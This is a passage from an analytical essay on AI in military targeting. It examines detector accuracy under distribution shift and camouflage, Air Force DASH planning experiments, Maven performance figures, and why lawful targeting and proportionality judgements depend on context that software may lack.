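- In a *concept shift*, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes, as when the enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary bakery vans.

Ordinary weather can greatly reduce accuracy. Maven was roughly 60% accurate overall but less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times.

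With camouflage, an opponent is deliberately trying to cause errors. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types with and without camouflage. Its score for naming and locating the vehicles, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Foliage lowered the score most. Most of the vehicles were close and still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Accuracy might fall less if a force needed to know only that something was an armoured vehicle.

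An enemy, unlike the weather, responds to a detector's success. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that a clever adversary will try to change a problem that AI becomes good at solving. The enemy in the launcher example could set out 100 decoys that the detector flags as often as real launchers. The detector would still find 95 launchers, but it would raise 388 flags in total, and its precision would fall from 32% to about 24%. Decoys and camouflage fool people too, but a person may notice that the enemy has changed tactics, whereas a detector with a fixed set of labels has to give the new object an old label or ignore it.

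Software can detect when new data differ from the data a model was trained on, but not always. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), three image classifiers scored high on unseen pictures from the dataset used to train them and lower on pictures from other datasets. The monitoring tools generally detected the change more often when they compared larger batches of images, so a force may have to wait longer for a more reliable warning.

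Estimating performance from a detector's own outputs is also risky. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that one family of such methods tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift. The paper offers a better method, but a force still needs some confirmed outcomes to know whether any estimate is right.

### From a label to a legal category

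A detector learns the labels people attached to its training examples, such as "truck", but the law allows an attack on an object only if it is a military objective at the time. Even a perfect truck detector, which would find every truck leaving the warehouse in the earlier example, would not reveal whether they carried drones or flour.

Some labels are more useful than others for deciding whether an object can lawfully be attacked. An enemy missile launcher is military by nature, so identifying one correctly settles much of the legal question about the object, though not whether the attack would be proportionate. A truck is usually civilian, so identifying one correctly settles very little.

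The gap is wider still for people. Israel's Lavender system drew on patterns of phone calls, messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence, according to Wood and colleagues, whose account relies mainly on journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. A fighter may move often to avoid attack, but so may a family fleeing the fighting. Even if such software accurately found people whose data resembled those of known militants, that accuracy would not measure how many of the people it found were lawful targets.

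In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, describes two ways such patterns could mislead. Software might flag someone because of a remote link to a fighter, such as having attended the same school. Or it might treat all school buses as targets after fighters misused one. These cases are hypothetical, but both could happen without any fault in the underlying data, since the link to the fighter and the misuse of the bus may both be real.

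Kahneman and Klein describe a similar habit in people, who often answer an easier question in place of a difficult one without noticing. An organisation can do the same by choosing a label it can measure. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, warn that developers may optimise systems for technical performance instead of legal compliance. A label can still be useful evidence, but it is a mistake to report how well the software predicts the label as how often it identifies lawful targets.

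### Will more data and general-purpose models close the gap?

A reasonable objection is that this boundary keeps moving. Face recognition once seemed to require a person, and general-purpose models can now handle images and requests that their developers never listed in advance. On this view, a problem is poorly defined today only because nobody has collected enough data on it yet.

The camouflage experiment partly supports the objection. Stein and colleagues used a general-purpose image editor to paint artificial camouflage onto their training photographs. Adding these images raised the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering about 44% of the loss without training on any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The method did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type that the editor could not reproduce convincingly, until the researchers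 adapted the editor using 14 pairs of images. They also knew which kinds of camouflage they were preparing for, which would not be the case if an enemy invented a new kind.

General-purpose models do not remove the problem of shift either. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of vision models of this kind, treats lighting, weather and image quality as threats to performance. It also casts doubt on whether a single threshold can cleanly separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

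Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by whether data are plentiful or sparse, and by whether people can define the required judgement in advance. Logistics suits automation because it has plentiful data and defined judgements. When the goal is clear but data are sparse, as in their example of targeting errors, more data should help. Intelligence and planning often have plentiful data but difficult judgements, so more data may improve predictions without determining what the commander should value.

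Their essay predates today's language models, which can also answer questions of judgement fluently. That weakens the old argument that a machine can work only with categories fixed in advance. But measuring how often those answers are right still requires a standard. The disagreement that Statman and colleagues found means that proportionality largely lacks one. A government could impose a standard, for instance by fixing a maximum number of expected civilian deaths for each type of target. The software could then apply that rule consistently, but its accuracy in following the rule would not show that the rule matched the law.

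Showing that a task had become tightly defined would require several kinds of evidence. Before anyone scored the machine, independent experts with the same full information would have to agree on the right answer in nearly all cases. The system's detection rate, precision and calibration would then have to hold up in places, seasons and sensor conditions absent from its training data, with a realistic mix of targets and bystanders. They would also have to hold up when people who knew how the system worked tried to deceive it. Finally, the force would need to learn the truth about a sample of real cases soon enough to notice a decline in performance. That sample would have to include cases the software had not flagged, because false negatives would otherwise go undetected.

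This evidence would apply only to the task tested. Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven moved from video analysis into targeting through operators' experiments. Good results at finding vehicles in video would not have shown that Maven could choose which ones to attack. Likewise, software might meet the standard for recognising a rifle in a man's hands, but that would not settle whether he is taking part in hostilities. Software that has met the standard can also stop meeting it. If the enemy starts making convincing dummy launchers, the force has to test its launcher detector again.

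## Where machines have outperformed people in military tasks

Armed forces have published few tests that scored people and machines on the same military task. The fullest series is a set of planning contests that the US Air Force began in Las Vegas in 2025. Machines have been much faster than people throughout the series, and in one round the best of them also made far fewer errors. In tests of finding targets in images, however, people did better than the software in the latest public figures.

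### Planning an attack

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of Air Force wargames. The Air Force divides the work of command into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each of the three 2025 rounds covered one. Software teams spend about two weeks building a tool for that decision and test it with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. A round in May 2026, called MASH, combined the three decisions.

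| Round | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out what could be done about a unit or event | Seven times faster with AI | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons available for a target | Answers in under 10 seconds | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Build a course of action around the chosen weapon | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of human plans |
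| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Faster, with analysis still under way | No figure announced |

In DASH 1, a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, they made decisions seven times as fast and came up with three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Practice may explain part of the gain because the assisted run came second, but it probably doesn't explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

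The size of the machines' speed advantage in DASH 2 depends on how it is measured. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team running the experiments, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the number of plans produced per unit of time and found a 400-fold difference. Comparing only the waiting times gives a factor of 120. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. The machines were much faster on any of these measures, but the eight seconds covers only generating the plans, not the time a person needs to check them.

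Checking the machines' plans could easily take longer than generating them. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that AI produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. According to the same account, about 70% of one tool's solutions were valid, and a single fix would have raised that above 90%. At a 70% rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. The tools also ranked their solutions, so a battle manager might look at only the first few, in which case the quality of the ranking would matter much more than the number of solutions.

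Officers who saw the DASH 2 plans gave a less favourable account than the press release. Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the mistakes were subtle. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he gave the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. These accounts are consistent with the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people, since the crews made mistakes too. But the announcement gave no human error rate, so "on par" could mean that both were good or that both were poor.

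Some of the benefit may have come from options the crews would have overlooked. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane when he needs to investigate something, although a space-based sensor might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A tool that lists every available sensor could help him even if it ranked them badly, as long as he could recognise a bad suggestion.

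### The 97% result

DASH 3 is the strongest published evidence that a machine can plan better than people as well as faster. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The best machine reached 97%, Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Henley also writes that the machines were "up to 90% faster" and produced plans in under a minute. A 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so the two speed figures probably describe different tools or different measurements.

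In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained why the human score was so low. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read. The best software retained the whole briefing, but its developers had first translated it into a form the software could use and cleaned up every spreadsheet.

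The result still has some value despite these conditions, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and remembering the range of every missile is an advantage. DASH 3 supports the claim that software with well-prepared data can combine forces into workable plans more reliably than hurried people working outside their specialism. It doesn't show how the software would compare with an experienced staff planning the sort of air strike that staff trains for.

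The Air Force also compared its best tool with the people as a group. Seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the military, but the announcement gave a viability score only for the winner. When a winner is picked after the event, its score tends to overstate its ability. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 95% through luck alone. That much luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the winning tool would probably score somewhat lower if tested again. A commander choosing software would also want to know whether the second-best tool reached 90% or 50%.

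It is unclear what counted as a "viable" plan. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part, listed decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as criteria for assessing software. It included questions about how error-free the human-machine team's decisions would be and how many opportunities the team would miss. When the Air Force announced the results, it did not explain who judged the plans, what made one fail, or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines.

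The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The best tool's 97% viability score therefore does not show that it would have avoided the previous round's mistake with infrared weapons and clouds. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. This description is consistent with a high viability score if a viable plan can still need work.

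The listed measures did not include lawfulness or civilian harm, and the DASH 2 invitation, carried by BidNet Direct, set out the same four. Risk to civilians did have some place in the experiments, since DefenseScoop names it among the factors that battle managers weigh when they choose a weapon. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes the task in DASH 1 as finding actions that were "possible, permissible and desirable". A judge might have counted a plan that broke the rules of engagement as an error, but the published scores do not separate such errors from others, such as a shortage of fuel. In the earlier warehouse example, a plan to strike at five in the morning with the right bomb and aircraft could be tactically valid even though all six bakers would be at work next door.

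Generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The 2026 rounds have not yet filled these gaps. In MASH, tools from different companies passed their results to one another. One program proposed actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built the plan, so an error in the first step could have carried through to the last. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice. Henley quotes him in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* as saying that the options were accurate, but gives no viability score. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI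 tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was continuing and that the early trend was towards faster decisions.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a further round in July 2026 changed the rules of engagement during play. That would be a good test of whether software stops proposing an attack once the rules forbid it, but the Air Force announced no results on this. Ohlund also said that future experiments would present problems with no perfect answer. Those will be harder to score than DASH 3 was, and a single percentage will be less informative.

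### Finding targets in images

In the last public comparison for Maven, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. The published figures do not separate missed targets from false alarms, and they do not include analysts' accuracy in the poor conditions that roughly halved the software's accuracy.

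Terrain greatly affected how well the models performed. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

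Computer vision has improved greatly since these tests, so Maven may no longer get four objects in ten wrong. Officials have since published figures for speed and volume instead, which don't show how accurate it is now. Asked about progress in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image analysis, said that latency, the delay in running the models, had improved by 80% in a year. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, he said that analysts had gone through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help.

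Whitworth also explained why finding objects in satellite images is difficult. A face fills about 80% of the picture at an automated passport gate, whereas the object an analyst wants may fill 0.02% of a satellite image, and its owner is often trying to hide it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in large offensives against targets in the open. His estimate comes from experience at the front, not a controlled test, but as a manufacturer he had little commercial reason to understate the technology's performance.

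A machine that is less accurate than people can still find more targets because it searches more images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that a commercial satellite company's technology chief said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. If 100 launchers are spread evenly over 1,000 images, and analysts have time to review only 100 images, they will find about eight launchers if they detect 84% of those in the images they review. Software that detects only 60% of launchers but searches every image will find 60. The analysts then have to sort those 60 from the false alarms, and may have more checking to do than before.

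US forces in Afghanistan used a tool called *Raven Sentry* to predict which areas were at risk of insurgent attack. It drew on news reports, social media, imagery and environmental factors to direct analysts' attention to a region, where they continued the work themselves. More generally, the Modern War Institute (2026) says that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects "at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy", and that the objects need a definable signature.

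### Doing more with fewer people

The most quoted claim about Maven is that about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps, using it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, reportedly matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps brought the software into service.

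The hundredfold reduction in staff is so large that Maven probably accounts for much of it. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war fought twenty years earlier. Communications, sensors and office software also improved over those years, and an exercise has no real enemy who hides and lies. The comparison also covers only how much work the two cells did. Nobody has shown that the 20 people would have been right as often as the 2,000, or would have noticed as many reasons to leave a target alone.

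Much of the time saved may come from work that involves little judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data from different places and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that collected all the data instantly would make the process about 33 times faster, even if people did the analysis as before. The speedup would be a good reason to buy the software, but not evidence that it analyses data better than people do.

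The corps also aims to make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* attributes this goal to the same research as the staffing claim. If 20 people split the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In a speech covered by Breaking Defense (2025), Whitworth described the goal as 1,000 "high-quality" decisions, including decisions to dismiss targets. He also said that, in an exercise, one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. He did not explain how the army would measure quality in either case.

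In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's report that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous NGA official had told her of the same fivefold gain. These figures count different things, targets struck and targets processed, and neither measures how many decisions were correct. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but CSIS gives only productivity figures, which can't show whether rigor or judgment suffered.

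### Fast physical control

Missile defence is the oldest case in which machines do something people cannot. A ballistic missile may fall at more than a kilometre a second, too fast for any crew to track it and calculate an intercept by hand. Comparing machines with people is therefore of little use here, and the useful measure is how often the system works.

The success rate of Patriot missiles has been hard to establish. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that they had succeeded against most of the Iraqi Scuds they engaged. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead for only about 9% of the engagements. The Army had collected too little data to tell whether the others had succeeded. Patriot's nine engagements in 2003 are better documented, and nearly all of them succeeded, though that record excludes its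 failures to recognise friendly aircraft.

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament between AI pilots flying simulated F-16s. The winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. It aimed and manoeuvred with great precision and often won with head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. But DARPA tested it against only one person, and the simulated aircraft carried only guns. The simulator also gave the software its opponent's exact position at all times, which a real pilot has to work out from radar, radio and a view partly blocked by the aircraft.

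DARPA and the Air Force later moved this kind of software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and, according to DARPA, did not have to switch the software off during the dogfights. The flights showed that the software could fly safely close to another aircraft, a major step beyond a simulator, but DARPA did not announce who won, so they did not show that it fought better than a person. In 2025 Saab and Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in mock long-range combat. They reported that it manoeuvred by itself and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but this does not show that it fought better than a person either.

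Pilots also have to trust such software enough to leave it on. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in an earlier DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot turned the tool off before it could help because he thought it would endanger him.

### Which results show better accuracy

| Evidence | Comparison with people | What it supports |
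|---|---|---|
| DASH 3 | Best tool against crews facing unfamiliar problems | More viable plans, and faster |
| AlphaDogfight | Winning software against one pilot in a simulator | Better aim and manoeuvre with perfect information |
| DASH 1 and 2 | Crews with and without tools | Greater speed and volume, with similar error rates |
| Maven image tests, reported in 2024 | Software against analysts | Better human accuracy |
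| 18th Airborne Corps | Exercise against a wartime cell from 2003 | Similar output with far fewer staff |
| Maven in Iran | Officials' and journalists' before-and-after figures | Greater speed and volume |
| MASH | One captain's account of his own team | Greater speed, as the user experienced it |
| X-62A and Gripen flights | No published score | Software can control a real fighter |
| Missile defence | No person could do the task | Speed that people cannot match |

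Only DASH 3 and AlphaDogfight show machines making better choices than people, rather than making similar choices faster or doing things no person could attempt. Both took place in simulations, and both compared the best of several programs with people who had not had to win a contest to take part. The software also received information in a form that suited it, from cleaned-up spreadsheets in DASH 3 and from the simulator in AlphaDogfight. An armed force could remove much of the doubt about planning with a fairly cheap experiment. It would give experienced staffs problems from their own specialism, publish every tool's scores, and have judges mark the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. If the judges included a legal adviser, the Air Force would also learn how many of the viable plans a commander could lawfully approve.

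## Why legal judgements about targets depend on context

A tactically valid plan of attack can still be unlawful, and the usual argument for keeping a person in the decision runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on how the enemy uses an object or intends to use it, on what the people there are doing, and on the civilian harm the attacker should expect at the time.
2. The machine's inputs often leave out some of these facts.
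3. Some of the questions call for evaluation as well as recognition.
4. So accurate recognition does not establish that an attack is lawful.
5. So someone or something must make a further judgement.
6. That judgement must be human.

The argument gives good reason to think that a further judgement is needed, but it does not follow that a human must make it, because a better machine might be able to. That conclusion requires another premise, either that only people can make the judgement well enough or that only people can be held responsible for it. The first premise needs evidence about performance, whereas the second could be true even if machines performed better.

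A system can correctly recognise a target that is unlawful to attack, and this mismatch can arise at several stages. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* divides the use of systems such as Lavender into three stages: deciding which kinds of people the law allows an attacker to target, sorting individuals into those groups, and finding them. A system could sort a man into the wrong group and then correctly locate him. The article therefore argues that attackers must take precautions at every stage. The precautions needed depend on which kind of context is missing.

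### Facts missing from the data

Suppose a drone camera shows a man with a rifle outside a house at night, in a town where looting has broken out. Software correctly recognises the rifle, but the man's legal protection depends on why he is guarding the house, which the video does not show. If he is protecting his family from looters, he keeps his protection as a civilian, because the ICRC's 2009 guidance does not count defence against unlawful violence as taking a direct part in hostilities. If he is guarding an ammunition store inside the house against the attacking army, he is probably taking a direct part.

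A sharper camera would not show the missing facts, which are what the house contains and whom the man expects. A neighbour might know them, or an intercepted call might reveal them. Software could use these facts too if somebody supplied them, so their absence is mainly a reason to collect more information, and to hold fire when nobody can get it. A commander watching the same video has an advantage over the software only if he or she knows something else, for example that half the households in the town own a rifle, which an officer on another continent may not know.

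Software that lacks the decisive facts still produces an output from the data it has. University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, gives the example of a middle-aged man walking down a road, whom AI is more likely to identify as a target than a woman on the same road. Woodcock also describes a program that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs in photographs but relied on the snow in the background. Software assessing the man outside the house could rely on his sex, age and visible rifle in the same way.

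### Facts that have changed

Suppose a school closes because of fighting. An enemy headquarters moves in during March and leaves in May, and by June displaced families are sleeping in the classrooms. An analyst who labelled the building a headquarters in April was right, but an officer who relies on that label in June may kill the families. An outdated map may similarly have caused the strike on the school in Minab.

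How quickly a label goes out of date depends on the place. If a building has a 2% chance of changing use each day, the chance that nothing has changed after 60 days is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. At 0.5% a day, it is about 74%. An officer who knows that the front line has just moved through the town has good reason to use the higher rate.

Software can help a great deal with this problem. It can record the date of every observation, lower the confidence assigned to each one as it ages, and request a new image before an attack, for thousands of buildings at once. Missing context of this kind is a reason to improve software and collect fresher data at least as much as it is a reason to rely on human judgement.

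But Article 52(2) lists purpose as well as use. Lawyers generally read purpose as the enemy's intended future use, which a new image cannot always show. If the enemy has ordered its headquarters back into the school after the families leave, the empty building may already be a military objective. An attacker would have to know about the order or infer it from other evidence.

### Conduct whose meaning depends on its setting

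Soldiers may not attack an enemy who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that surrender will be much harder for machines to recognise than a tank, because surrender is an act of communication. The surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it unreasonable for the enemy to miss it. The signals for surrender vary between countries and types of unit.

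Fighters also sometimes fake surrender, which the law forbids. A machine that spared everyone with raised hands would be easy to fool, but one that ignored raised hands after a single deception would kill people who were really surrendering. The philosopher Robert Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could not learn to tell real surrenders from fake ones, but in 2015 he expected this to take decades.

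In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, thinks this makes the task sound harder than it is. He points out that the law mostly relies on visible behaviour. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, so a machine could treat surrender as something to recognise and classify. In his view, soldiers can follow such rules because the rules do not require mind-reading, which people do badly.

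Heller seems right about clear signals, and armies can make signals clearer in advance. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. When soldiers follow them, identifying a surrender depends more on recognizing prescribed signals than on interpreting behaviour. But a soldier who has never seen the instructions has the same right to surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I covers anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, and those circumstances include how much the surrendering soldier could be expected to know.

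Some people who are out of the fight give no signal of it. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, includes in this group people who are defenceless because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. A wounded man crawling towards a rifle may want to keep fighting, or he may be trying to reach shelter beyond it. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. The disagreement is therefore about how common such cases are, which probably varies a great deal between a naval battle and a town.

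### Values to be weighed

Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* discusses an electrical substation that supplies military equipment as well as homes, hospitals and water pumps. In a simpler version, a power station supplies an enemy air-defence radar and a hospital. Much of what the commander needs to know is factual: how long repairs would take, how much fuel the hospital has for its generator, and how many patients depend on electrical equipment.

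Suppose software correctly forecasts that an attack would switch off the radar for 36 hours and that two patients would die after the generator ran out of fuel. The commander still has to decide whether two deaths would be excessive, and the answer depends on what the 36 hours are worth. They may be worth a great deal if aircraft must fly past the radar tonight to relieve a surrounded unit, but almost nothing if no flights are due.

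A programmer could create a common unit for harm and advantage, for instance by treating an attack as excessive if

wH > A

where H is the expected number of civilian deaths, A is a score for military advantage, and w is the number of points that each death counts for. Suppose a planner scores the 36 hours at 60 points. If each death counts for 20 points, the harm comes to 40 and the program approves the attack. If each death counts for 40, the harm comes to 80 and the program rejects it. No measurement of the radar, the power station or the hospital could show which weight is right. Nor could the programmer simply copy the weight from expert opinion, given how much the officers and legal and moral experts in Statman and colleagues' study disagreed.

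Some comparisons don't need a common unit. If jamming the radar would gain the same 36 hours without harming anyone, the commander should do that, and software that finds such an option is valuable. Nearly everyone would also agree that killing a hundred patients to silence one radio is excessive. The lack of a common unit matters most in less clear cases, where reasonable commanders may disagree even when they accept the same facts.

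### What collateral-damage estimates calculate

Armed forces already use software to estimate the civilian harm from an attack. In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them killed or injured

Planners estimate casualties from the floor area a weapon would affect in a given building and the density of people inside, which they can take from a reference table. Suppose a blast would cover 2,000 square metres and kill or injure 30% of the people there. If the table gives one person per 100 square metres, the estimate is six casualties. If displaced families have crowded in and the true density is four times as high, the estimate should be 24. The calculation is the same in both cases, but a planner has to know about the families to use the right density.

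The formula has no term for military advantage, so it cannot show whether the harm would be excessive. It can also miss harm that happens later or somewhere else. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey points out that such models often omit secondary explosions and knock-on effects. An estimate for the power station might include the night shift but not the two patients across town.

For years the US military combined these estimates with *non-combatant casualty cut-off values*. Each value set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher-level approval. Some were as low as zero, and others reportedly reached 30. The values determined who had to approve an attack, not whether it was lawful. According to Dorsey, the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

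### Do numbers distort judgement or discipline it?

Dorsey thinks that cut-off values unintentionally affected legal judgement. A commander who knows that ten expected deaths would require a general's approval may come to see nine as acceptable, and stop looking for ways to reduce nine to two. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial number *anchoring*. It would also be a legal problem, because the duty to minimise civilian harm still applies below the cut-off. A single number makes it easy for commanders to start with proportionality, which Dorsey argues should be a last safeguard, reached only after they have taken every feasible precaution.

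Dorsey calls the belief that measurable inputs can capture a complex legal or moral judgement the *quantification fallacy*. She traces this way of thinking back to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores relied on subjective and manipulated data and left out much of what was happening in the villages. She thinks AI could spread the fallacy further by producing more numbers, faster and with more apparent precision.

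The historical argument is a persuasive warning, but it doesn't establish how much a number on a screen changes a commander's decision. Dorsey relies largely on research about anchoring and automation in other settings. She also says that algorithmic systems will always lack the flexibility for such judgements. That prediction about future technology is much harder to defend than her claim that current estimates leave things out.

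Woodcock is more concerned with the choices that software offers a commander. Her doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), argues that decision-support systems can enable and constrain "choice architectures", the settings in which people choose, even when people keep the power to decide. Suppose the software lists three ways to bomb the power station, ranked by expected casualties. The commander may compare them carefully and pick the least harmful without noticing that the list left out jamming the radar or waiting until the hospital had refuelled its generator.

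Woodcock also objects to software that recommends a verdict on proportionality. Such software would compare a proposed attack with patterns in earlier data, but the law requires the commander to judge each attack in its own circumstances. The objection is strongest when a relevant feature of the attack has no counterpart in the data. It is weaker as a general claim about how people differ from machines, since commanders also learn from earlier cases, and Dorsey herself recommends using comparisons with past attacks to train them.

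In the University of Amsterdam interview, Woodcock says that commanders need "space to hesitate". The extra time helps if someone can use it to ask why there are so few options, telephone the hospital or find out whether the radar matters tonight. A commander who spends another hour looking at the same three options may not make a better decision.

Numerical forecasts can also make judgement more careful by raising the standard of care that the law requires. Without a model of the electricity grid, Geairon argues, a planner might recognise that an attack could affect hospitals but have little idea how badly or for how long. That leaves the commander wide latitude in deciding what was foreseeable. Once a simulation has shown which hospitals would lose power, the commander can no longer plausibly treat the danger as remote.

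Geairon has some criticisms of these models. In wartime, people improvise repairs, share generators and bring in supplies by informal routes that appear in no database. A model may also handle blackouts well but miss slower harm, such as the loss of a school that had served as a shelter and a meeting place. A commander who sees a precise figure for the blackout may give it too much weight because there is no figure for the school.

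Numbers seem most useful as forecasts that someone can check. If software predicts six casualties and investigators later find 24, the armed force can look for the error and correct the density table. Dorsey also wants forces to compare their estimates with the harm they actually cause, so she and Geairon disagree less than their emphasis suggests. A score for excessiveness can't be checked this way, because no investigation can show how many points each death should have counted for.

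### How well people read context

People sometimes supply context that a machine lacks. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

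Petrov did more than recognise signs of an attack. He considered what an attack of that size would be for, and concluded that it made no sense. But the case is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests. Petrov later said he had not been certain, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. A simple rule requiring radar confirmation could have led to the same result without any insight into American strategy. Petrov was also judging whether an attack was under way, not whether a target was lawful.

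On 3 October 2015, people with far more information about their target hit the wrong building. A US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people, 14 of them MSF staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). The crew had meant to hit a building several hundred metres away, where there were reports of Taliban fighters.

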